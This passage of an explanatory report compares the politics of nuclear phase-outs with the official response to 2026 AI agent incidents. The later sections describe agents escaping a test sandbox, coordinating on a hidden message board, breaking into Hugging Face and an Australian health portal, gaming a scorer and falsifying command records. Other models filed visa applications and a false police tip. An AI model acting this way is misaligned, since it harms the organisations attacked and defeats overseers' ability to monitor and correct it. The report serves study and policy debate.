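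The speed of the decision cost the government money. In 2013 a court in Hesse ruled that the state had unlawfully shut the Biblis plant in March 2011, partly because it had not heard the owner first. In 2016 the Constitutional Court upheld the phase-out but held that the utilities deserved compensation for some investments made in reliance on the extension, and for allowances they could no longer use. In 2021 the government agreed to pay them €2.4 billion. Vattenfall, a Swedish company that had claimed about €4.7 billion before an international tribunal, dropped its case.

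Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 cut gas supplies just as Germany's last three reactors were due to close. The chancellor, Olaf Scholz, overruled his coalition partners and let them run for three and a half more months without new fuel. The reactors closed on 15 April 2023. In a March 2025 poll, 55 per cent of Germans wanted to restart closed reactors, but only 32 per cent wanted to build new ones.

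### France, Britain and China

French governments committed to nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis, and by 2011 it supplied about three-quarters of the country's electricity. A state-controlled company ran all the plants. Fukushima still had some effect on French policy. François Hollande, whose Socialists had made an electoral pact with the Greens, won the presidency in 2012 on a promise to cut the nuclear share to half by 2025. A 2015 law adopted the target, a later government postponed it to 2035, and parliament dropped it in 2023. Only the two-reactor Fessenheim plant closed in those years, in 2020.

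Britain approved a new reactor, Sizewell B, in March 1987, less than a year after Chernobyl. It abandoned plans for several more in 1989, when the government was preparing to privatise the electricity industry and investors would not accept the costs. After Fukushima, the chief nuclear inspector reported that British plants were safe to keep running, and ministers confirmed eight possible sites for new reactors the same year.

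China's cabinet suspended approvals for new plants five days after the earthquake. It resumed them in October 2012, 19 months later, with stricter design requirements and only for coastal sites. The pause was longer than Britain's or France's. A country can therefore react strongly to an accident and still build more reactors afterwards, if nobody outside the government can make the pause permanent.

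### What predicts a phase-out

In January 1986, three months before Chernobyl, the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared the anti-nuclear movements of France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. He argued that a movement's effect depended on how open political institutions were to new demands and how well the government could carry out its policies despite opposition. French protests were large, but the institutions gave protesters few ways to influence policy, and the state could build the reactors it had planned.

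Later research pays more attention to competition between parties. *The Politics of Nuclear Energy in Western Europe*, a 2017 volume edited by Wolfgang Müller and Paul Thurner, focuses on it. The argument is that a big party has more to fear from anti-nuclear voters if a smaller party can win seats with their support, or if the big party needs the smaller one to form a government. Germany and Belgium fit this well. The Belgian Greens entered government in 1999, after an election dominated by dioxin in animal feed rather than nuclear power, and obtained a phase-out law in 2003. Finland, which also elects its parliament by proportional representation, fits badly. Its Greens were in government in 2002 when parliament approved a new reactor, and the project went ahead after they resigned.

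Fallout can also change votes. Mehic (2023), in *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents*, compared caesium contamination from Chernobyl in Swedish municipalities with votes for the Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988. After adjusting for opinions on nuclear power before the accident, he found that people in areas with more fallout were more likely to vote Green. Survey data suggested that the change came from voters who followed local media closely. This is better evidence than a comparison of countries, because the rain that brought down the fallout had nothing to do with a municipality's politics. But it explains differences within Sweden, not the national phase-out, which Sweden had adopted six years before Chernobyl.

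Referendums have gone both ways. Swiss voters rejected a phase-out in 1990 and again in 2003, when only 34 per cent supported it. In 2016 they rejected fixed closing dates for existing reactors, but six months later 58 per cent approved the ban on new ones. The effect of a referendum seems to depend mostly on its timing, as Berlusconi understood, because a vote held soon after an accident can turn the public mood into law before it fades.

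Dependence on nuclear power seems to affect how fast countries close reactors more than whether they promise to. Italy, which got less than 5 per cent of its electricity from reactors, closed them within three years of its vote. Germany, which got 22 per cent in 2010, took twelve years. Switzerland and Belgium got around 40 to 50 per cent. Switzerland set no closure dates, while Belgium set distant ones and then postponed them for five of its seven reactors.

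Aleh Cherp and colleagues compared Germany with Japan in 2017 and reached a related conclusion, that the Fukushima accident ended a German nuclear industry already in decline. The two countries' energy policies were similar until the late 1980s and diverged long before the accident. Electricity demand grew faster in Japan, which also had more reason to worry about its energy imports, while the German nuclear industry stagnated in competition with domestic coal.

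None of these explanations can be tested properly with so few countries. If each country is scored yes or no on four factors, such as a strong green party, a binding referendum, high dependence and domestic coal, there are

2⁴ = 16 combinations

and the table above has ten countries. Nor did those countries decide independently, since governments watched one another closely in 2011. The scoring also depends on the date. In 1990 a researcher would have counted Sweden as a country that was giving up nuclear power, and in 2011 as one that had changed its mind. The evidence is good enough to show that the accident alone does not determine the result, and that organised opponents with a proposal ready are a large advantage. It cannot show how much each factor contributes.

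### The cost of the German closures

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates the cost to Germany of closing more than half of its nuclear capacity after Fukushima. It uses hourly power plant data and a machine-learning model to estimate how other plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open, and compares this with what happened. Coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The estimated cost to society was €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by local air pollution.

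These figures replace a higher estimate from Jarvis and colleagues' 2019 working paper, which put the cost at about $12 billion a year. The working paper's figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), still circulates widely.

The economists conclude that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. A rough calculation supports them. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years in total and have had two accidents with very large releases, or one in 10,000 reactor-years. Ten German reactors with that record would have a 0.1 per cent chance of such an accident each year. For the closures to pay for themselves, the accident would have to cost at least

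€3 billion ÷ 0.001 = €3 trillion

or €8 trillion at the upper estimate. Japan's government puts the full cost of Fukushima at about ¥23 trillion, which is less than €200 billion. Germany is more densely populated than Fukushima Prefecture, so an accident there could cost several times as much, but probably not fifteen times.

The comparison assumes, perhaps wrongly, that Germany would have built as much wind and solar power if its reactors had kept running. Utilities with nuclear plants had reason to oppose renewable subsidies, and the phase-out gave politicians a reason to defend them, so some of that growth may have depended on the closures. Coal plants produced about half as much electricity in 2023 as in 2010, and would have produced even less if the reactors had stayed open and renewable energy had grown as it did. The older reactors would have closed during the 2010s anyway under the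 2002 law, so part of the harm resulted from that law rather than the decision made after Fukushima. But even if the true figure is half the lower estimate, the air pollution probably killed several hundred people a year, while nobody in Germany had died from a reactor accident.

### Reactor construction after Chernobyl

A country can give up nuclear power through a phase-out or, less visibly, when its utilities stop building reactors. In a preliminary draft, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) argue that Chernobyl caused a worldwide slowdown in construction and that fossil fuel interests used the accident to bring it about.

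They first compare 34 countries before and after the accident with the equation

y = β × Post + country effects + controls

where y is the yearly change in a country's number of operating reactors, and Post equals 1 in the years after Chernobyl. After allowing for each country's own trend, they find that growth fell by about one reactor a year in the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, and by 0.3 in the other 19.

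The design is weak because every country is in the "after" group at the same time. β therefore also includes the effects of anything else that changed around 1986, such as the collapse in oil prices that year and the slower growth of electricity demand. The measure also counts reactors entering service, most of which utilities had ordered about ten years earlier. American utilities never completed the reactors they ordered between 1974 and 1978 and then ordered none for decades, so the supply of new American plants would have run out around 1990 even without Chernobyl. Contrary to the draft, the American total kept growing after the accident, from 90 in 1985, by the draft's own count, to 112 in 1990.

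An abstract of an earlier version, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. Such delays could take effect quickly, which partly answers the objection about timing. The abstract also reports a larger slowdown in democracies with big fossil fuel reserves. Construction starts would be a better measure, and Zsuzsanna Csereklyei used them in a 2014 study. She found that Chernobyl reduced construction starts worldwide but Three Mile Island did not, and that Chernobyl's effect faded in some regions after ten to fourteen years.

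The draft's evidence on lobbying is more original. In the US Congress, donations from fossil fuel companies were associated with more anti-nuclear votes only after Chernobyl, and mainly on close votes. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions each gave about one extra anti-nuclear speech every eight months after the accident. Members sponsored by other unions did not, and those sponsored by miners' unions did not start talking more about health or clean air, so a general concern for safety is an unlikely explanation.

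The evidence that companies also gave more money is weaker. Makarin and colleagues report a 40 per cent rise in donations in the 1986 election cycle, but the result is only marginally significant and disappears when they count only the firms that donated. They also found no increase in fossil fuel advertising. Democracies may also build slowly for reasons other than lobbying. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that political decentralisation tends to raise the cost and construction time of nuclear, coal and hydroelectric plants, particularly in highly democratic countries.

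The draft estimates that the missing reactors led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide through air pollution, though its three economists warn against taking the number literally. According to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*, the research implies that nearly 400 fewer reactors were built than earlier trends had projected, and that each would have saved more than 800,000 years of life. The total therefore depends on how many reactors would otherwise have been built. If utilities would have built only 100 more, the same method gives about 80 million years. That is still far more than any estimate of the years of life lost to Chernobyl's radiation, but American reactor orders in the 1970s give little reason to think that the earlier growth would have continued.

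Makarin and colleagues also point out that countries that stopped building reactors kept their old ones running past their planned retirement, and that older reactors have more accidents. Public fear of accidents may therefore have made accidents more likely.

### How long the decisions lasted

| Decision | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria's ban | November 1978 | In force | 48 years so far |
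| Sweden's phase-out | June 1980 | June 2010 | 30 years |
| Italy's first rejection | November 1987 | July 2009 | 21 years 8 months |
| Germany's first phase-out | April 2002 | December 2010 | 8 years 8 months |
| Germany's extension | December 2010 | March 2011 | 3 months |
| Belgium's phase-out | January 2003 | May 2025 | 22 years 4 months |
| Italy's second rejection | June 2011 | September 2026 | 15 years 3 months |
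| Germany's second phase-out | August 2011 | In force | 15 years 3 months so far |
| Taiwan's phase-out | October 2016 | March 2026 | 9 years 5 months |
| Switzerland's ban | May 2017 | Parliament voted to lift it in June 2026 | 9 years 1 month to that vote |

Each end date is when a parliament or government reversed the policy, and in most cases no new reactor followed. Worries about energy supply explain the recent reversals better than any new finding about reactor safety. Weibezahn (2026) lists Russia's war in Ukraine and the war on Iran among the crises behind the renewed debate over nuclear power. *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again* (Isachenkov, 2026) also links the war on Iran to the return to nuclear power.

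Belgium had planned to close its last reactors in 2025. A month after Russia invaded Ukraine, the government, which included the Greens, decided to keep the two newest until 2035. In May 2025 parliament repealed the phase-out law. The owner, Engie, had already prepared to close the older reactors and did not want to keep them, so two more shut down later that year, leaving two of Belgium's seven.

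Sweden ended its phase-out in 2010, when parliament voted by 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors. None did, and between 2015 and 2020 the owners closed four more because they were losing money. The government elected in 2022 removed the limits on the number of reactors and their locations, and since 2025 it has offered developers state loans and a guaranteed price. Vattenfall plans small reactors next to its Ringhals plant but does not expect the first before the mid-2030s.

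In September 2026, Italy's parliament approved a law that allows nuclear power to return, but the government still has to write the detailed rules. Opponents could collect signatures for another repeal referendum, the method that ended the 2009 plans.

In Taiwan, the Democratic Progressive Party won the 2016 election promising a "nuclear-free homeland", and a law set 2025 as the deadline. Voters removed the deadline in a 2018 referendum, but the government still let each reactor close when its 40-year licence expired. The last one closed in May 2025. That August, 74 per cent of voters in another referendum supported restarting it, but they made up only 21.7 per cent of the electorate, below the required 25 per cent. In March 2026, ten months after the last reactor closed, President Lai Ching-te, from the same party, announced plans to restart two plants. The state power company hopes to have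 the first running in 2028, which would end about three years without nuclear power.

Other phase-outs were even less durable. South Korea's president Moon Jae-in announced one in 2017 and abandoned it himself in February 2022. The Dutch parliament voted for a phase-out in 1994, but the country's last reactor is still running and the government wants to build two more. Spain plans to close its seven reactors between 2027 and 2035, though the government has said it would consider requests for a delay. By 2026, only Germany and Lithuania had closed every reactor and had no active plans to restart or replace them. Lithuania closed its reactors to join the European Union.

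Switzerland's parliament voted on 18 June 2026 to lift the ban on new nuclear plants that voters had approved nine years earlier (Dönmez (2026), *Swiss parliament backs lifting ban on new nuclear power plants*). Parties of the right and centre supported the change and those of the left opposed it, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power*. Opponents then collected more than 131,800 signatures for a referendum, which required 50,000 (Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026)). The ban stays in force until the referendum.

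Even if Switzerland lifts its ban on new reactors, a company would have to be willing to build one. Of the two largest nuclear companies, Alpiq says the question does not arise under present conditions, and Axpo says a single company could bear the risk only if the state took on most of it. Michel (2026), in *Switzerland Can Build Nuclear Power Plants Again*, quotes an estimate of 5 to 8 billion francs per gigawatt for construction, operation and dismantling. At that rate, replacing the two largest Swiss reactors, which total 2.24 gigawatts, would cost 11 to 18 billion francs. Michel thinks a new plant is unlikely to open before 2045.

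## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the official response

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had entered or used other organisations' computer systems without permission. The incidents caused no reported injuries, so their direct harm was closer to Three Mile Island's than to Chernobyl's. The July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, is the best documented, because OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators published accounts of it.

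### The test and its unsolved tasks

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had weaker safeguards than the company's public models because the company wanted to find out what the models could do.

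Most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity.

Some ExploitGym tasks may have no solution. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the attack. An unsolved task was therefore about

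(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved before. Part of that gap is unsurprising, since an agent that finishes its task has no need of help. But OpenAI also found that its agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible, and that some tried riskier methods the longer they worked.

### From a message board to Hugging Face

The behaviour had started in training two months earlier. On 12 May an agent left a note on an internal server that stored software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. Over the following weeks, agents turned the server into a message board and used it to reach the internet. One OpenAI team saw some of this in late May.

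On 4 July the agents' heavy use took the server down. Security staff removed some of the agents' access and rebuilt the server, which also wiped the message board. The managers who handled the outage did not know about the board or understand its significance, so OpenAI resumed the tests.

By 8 July the agents had a new board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours they had found a way to produce correct flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that an automatic scorer would reject flags obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for this. Many of the agents that later joined the attack on Hugging Face did so to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Their efforts didn't improve their scores.

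On 9 July an agent broke into a similar test that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, but found no answers there. The next day another agent collected 14 Hugging Face access credentials that were publicly exposed online and shared them on the board. By 11 July, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They eventually did so on dozens of servers and took full control of one. They also obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test data into a public dataset.

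About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These models write out their reasoning as they work, and some of it referred to the limits of the task. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" before returning to its goal. At least one other agent judged the activity malicious and did not take part.

On 13 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network. By 19 July they had administrator access to a computer cluster that supported the company's research.

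### Nine days to trace the attack

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It contained the attack, told law enforcement and published a warning on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face staff later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

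Unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems set off its alarm on 19 July. On 20 July its staff connected that activity with the attack on Hugging Face, nine days after the agents first ran commands there and four days after Hugging Face's warning. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and disclosed its role on 21 July.

Sweden likewise detected Chernobyl's fallout before Moscow announced the accident. Soviet officials already knew about it, however, whereas OpenAI had not yet connected its agents with the attack. Requiring labs to report attacks immediately would therefore have made no difference between 11 and 19 July. Better monitoring might have helped, as might a duty to report the unauthorised communication that OpenAI's staff had seen in May.

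### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risks, to investigate. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to the opening of their report, which appears in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They received about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and could talk to staff. They took no payment from OpenAI and stated that, except where noted, the company had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

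The agreement limited them to studying the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in connection with the Hugging Face attack, and nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July. They could not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how much damage the agents had done, or whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. They could not run Internal Model 1, which OpenAI had deactivated. Because they had so many transcripts and so little time, they relied heavily on AI models for the analysis, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

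Within those limits, they found that agents had deliberately falsified the record of their commands in at least 96 transcripts, more than 7 per cent of the total. The cases Greenblatt and his colleagues saw were simple tests of the technique, and the falsified records seemed intended to fool the scorer much more often than to fool people.

The investigation gives a fairly reliable picture of what the agents did that week. The public has only OpenAI's account of why nobody acted on what its staff saw in May. Mission Local points out that the investigators had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI responded properly to what it knew. The Kemeny Commission could answer that sort of question about Three Mile Island because it could compel testimony. METR and Redwood had no such power, and OpenAI could have refused them access.

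### Poor containment or a badly trained model

A sceptic can explain most of this as poor containment and conclude that the remedy is ordinary computer security. OpenAI told its agents to hack, gave them weaker safeguards than its public models, and set them tasks that no model had ever solved. It also left an internet-connected server within their reach and failed to pass on what one team had seen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

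OpenAI accepts that its safeguards failed, but it also blames the model's alignment (how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend). It found that a training run that contributed to Internal Model 1 reinforced complicated forms of cheating, which became more common during the run. Unauthorised messages between agents also increased during training. These behaviours would have existed even if the sandbox had held.

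The sceptics are probably right that better containment would have kept the agents out of Hugging Face. But poor containment explains the agents' escape better than it explains why hundreds of them attacked a company nobody had told them to attack. As at Three Mile Island, there can be more than one cause. The sceptics' argument also assumes that labs will stop making containment mistakes, but other labs have made them too.

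### Disclosures by Anthropic, Google and Meta

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes more incidents that the company reported in October. Anthropic had told one model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August. The department processed none of them. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and they criticised the delay. Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered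 cyberattacks*, a Reuters report published by CNA, notes that labs have often made such disclosures weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found the problem.

### Company pauses and the White House Accord

The companies acted before the government did. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions again. The company then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

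Each AI pause applied only to the company that announced it, and that company decided when to resume. By contrast, the NRC's licensing pause after Three Mile Island held up the whole industry.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories promised to work to keep their systems from hacking or accessing technical systems "in unintended ways", according to *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (Hindustan Times).

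The accord had no detailed timetable until 3 December, when the companies met officials and agreed on some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by the end of December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance. The accord gives nobody the power to make a company correct any serious faults the auditors find.

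### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, an under secretary at the defence department; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

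Anthropic's visa applications were the task force's first case. On 9 October the task force declared that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy the harm. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relays an Axios report that the task force considered this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. But the task force's statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. About a week later, Clayton cited the visa case as a reason the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The October declaration is therefore best understood as a strong demand from officials who have other ways to put pressure on companies.

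At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force put Michael in charge of building the reporting system and commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risks. It did not discuss new laws or rules.

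### A federal definition of a control incident

On 16 October three federal bodies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. The bodies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The document introduces the term "super intelligence control incident". According to Hoefer's summary, the term covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that undermine its operator's limits on the task or people's ability to oversee the agent.

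This is close to the definition of a rogue-agent incident, and it also excludes cases caused mainly by an attacker's instructions. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. By this standard, OpenAI already had an incident to report in May, when its agents first used the message board and reached the internet.

The practices also cover near misses, events that fell short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Hoefer thinks this matters because repeated near misses can show which safeguards are weak before one fails completely. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 was a near miss of that kind.

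A lab that follows the practices would preserve evidence and keep logs that an agent cannot secretly alter. Before restarting the system, it would reconstruct the agents' actions, look for the underlying cause, write a report and strengthen its controls. The document also gives labs channels for sharing information with NIST, the NSA and CISA. OpenAI's July outage shows why the investigation should come before the restart. The company fixed the server and restarted the tests before it understood what the agents had been doing.

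### Penalties and protection from liability

The more candid an incident report is, the more useful it is to someone suing the company, because it may record what engineers knew, when they knew it and which safeguards they had left out. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and honestly.

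The administration has sent mixed signals on this. The FTC was already investigating the major labs in September. On 17 October Clayton said that developers were responsible if their products hacked someone. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own AI task force, but Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the founding memorandum as concentrating on foreign states, criminal groups and fraud. An agent that acts without anyone's instruction doesn't fit easily into any of these categories.

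On 12 November the Super Intelligence Force discussed offering protection instead. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relays a Bloomberg report that officials urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, to encourage AI companies to report them. The Reuters report of the same meeting mentions protection only for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies. The two groups have different claims to protection, because a bank attacked by an agent is a victim, while the lab that ran the agent may have caused the damage through carelessness.

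### The duties in state law

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first of the state reporting laws. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, had written a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes SB 53 as a step back from direct regulation towards transparency and reporting. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes in its analysis of the bill that legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

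SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The California Legislature defined four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or bodily injury;
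- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The fourth kind of incident does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

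A state official told Mission Local that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". That is clearly true for the first three kinds of incident, because the attack injured nobody and nobody has reported damage anywhere near $1 billion. It is less clear for the fourth kind. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception for evaluations may not apply. The agents did falsify some records, but mostly to trick the scorer, and a lawyer would still have to show that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

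The visa applications and the false police tip are much further below the threshold. A model can break into a company, steal credentials and stay in its systems for days without causing a reportable incident, as long as nobody gets hurt and losses stay under $1 billion. This was the first issue that KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* raised about the law after the attack. OpenAI later proposed changes to SB 53. Fortune (2026) points out that these changes might also give the company an advantage over its competitors.

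New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it follows California's law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, the same threshold California uses for "large" developers. Illinois's SB 315 also provides for incident reports.

### The European Union's AI Act

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

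| Law | Time allowed for a report | Maximum penalty | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |

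A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets more precise deadlines for reporting incidents: 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, fundamental rights or the environment.

The Act's definition of a serious incident is wider than California's. It includes serious harm to property, without a specified sum, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, which could cover the theft of personal data. But most of the 2026 incidents could fall outside it. A visa form that no official processed did no harm to property, and a lab that catches an agent before it reaches anyone else's system has no such harm to report. The duty to report is also linked to models on the European market, and OpenAI never released Internal Model 1, the model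 behind most of the attack.

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face incident, according to GovAI, and the AI Office is investigating the company. Since August the office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines. The attack happened three weeks before those powers took effect, so the outcome may depend partly on which of OpenAI's actions the office examines. GovAI also says the EU's rules do not require an outside investigation of an incident or require the developer to share the lessons with other labs.

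The United Nations has no comparable powers. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, issued a brief on 21 September. The panel assesses evidence for governments, but it cannot inspect a lab or tell a country what to do.

### Binding, voluntary and proposed measures

In early December 2026, SB 53 and the AI Act were binding on the largest labs, and the RAISE Act was about to be. No federal statute specifically required a lab to report a rogue-agent incident. The White House Accord, the NIST, NSA and CISA practices, and the company pauses were all voluntary. Officials called immediate disclosure mandatory, but the penalty for not disclosing was unclear.

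The other measures were still proposals. GovAI recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training and internal use, and require independent investigations of serious incidents. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), US Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. An AI Kill Switch bill had not become law either.

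The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. When the new Congress meets in January, they will have 56 of the 100 senators and at least 259 of the 435 representatives. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that incident reporting and "kill switches" could attract large majorities from both parties. But Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding his veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would still need

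67 − 56 = 11 Republican senators

290 − 259 = 31 Republican representatives

to become law without his signature. Wiblin thinks this will be hard at the present level of concern, unless lawmakers weaken the rules until they are not especially useful.

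## Notification and assistance agreements for AI incidents

The Soviet Union's neighbours waited almost three days to hear about Chernobyl, and the 1986 notification convention was meant to prevent another such delay. The closest parallel in AI is from Australia, where an OpenAI agent broke into a government website in June 2026 and the company told the government in September.

### The Medicare statistics portal

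Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, publishes statistics through an online portal. As part of a test, OpenAI asked an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of its public products to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then moved on to the Medicare portal.

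The agent found a way to make the server run commands sent through the public page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server. The non-public material it viewed included aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

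Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the incident as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. It was a rogue-agent incident, since nobody had told the agent to break in and OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend".

### Eighty-three days

The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time, which was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, during a review of past activity that followed the Hugging Face attack. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, and the Australian government announced the incident on 24 September. The intervals were

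19 June to 12 August = 54 days from break-in to discovery

12 August to 10 September = 29 days from discovery to notice

10 September to 24 September = 14 days from notice to publication

Australia therefore waited 83 days for the notice. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* gives 84 because it counts from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email.

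American state laws set three deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents, all counted from discovery. OpenAI's notice would have missed all three.

| Deadline | Notice due | Days late |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 13 August | 28 |
| 72 hours | 15 August | 26 |
| 15 days | 27 August | 14 |

None of these deadlines applied, because the laws cover much more harmful events. Fischer and Presta (2026) find in *AI Goes Off Script* that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the laws' definitions. Even if California's law had applied, the report would have gone to a state office that has no duty to tell Australia.

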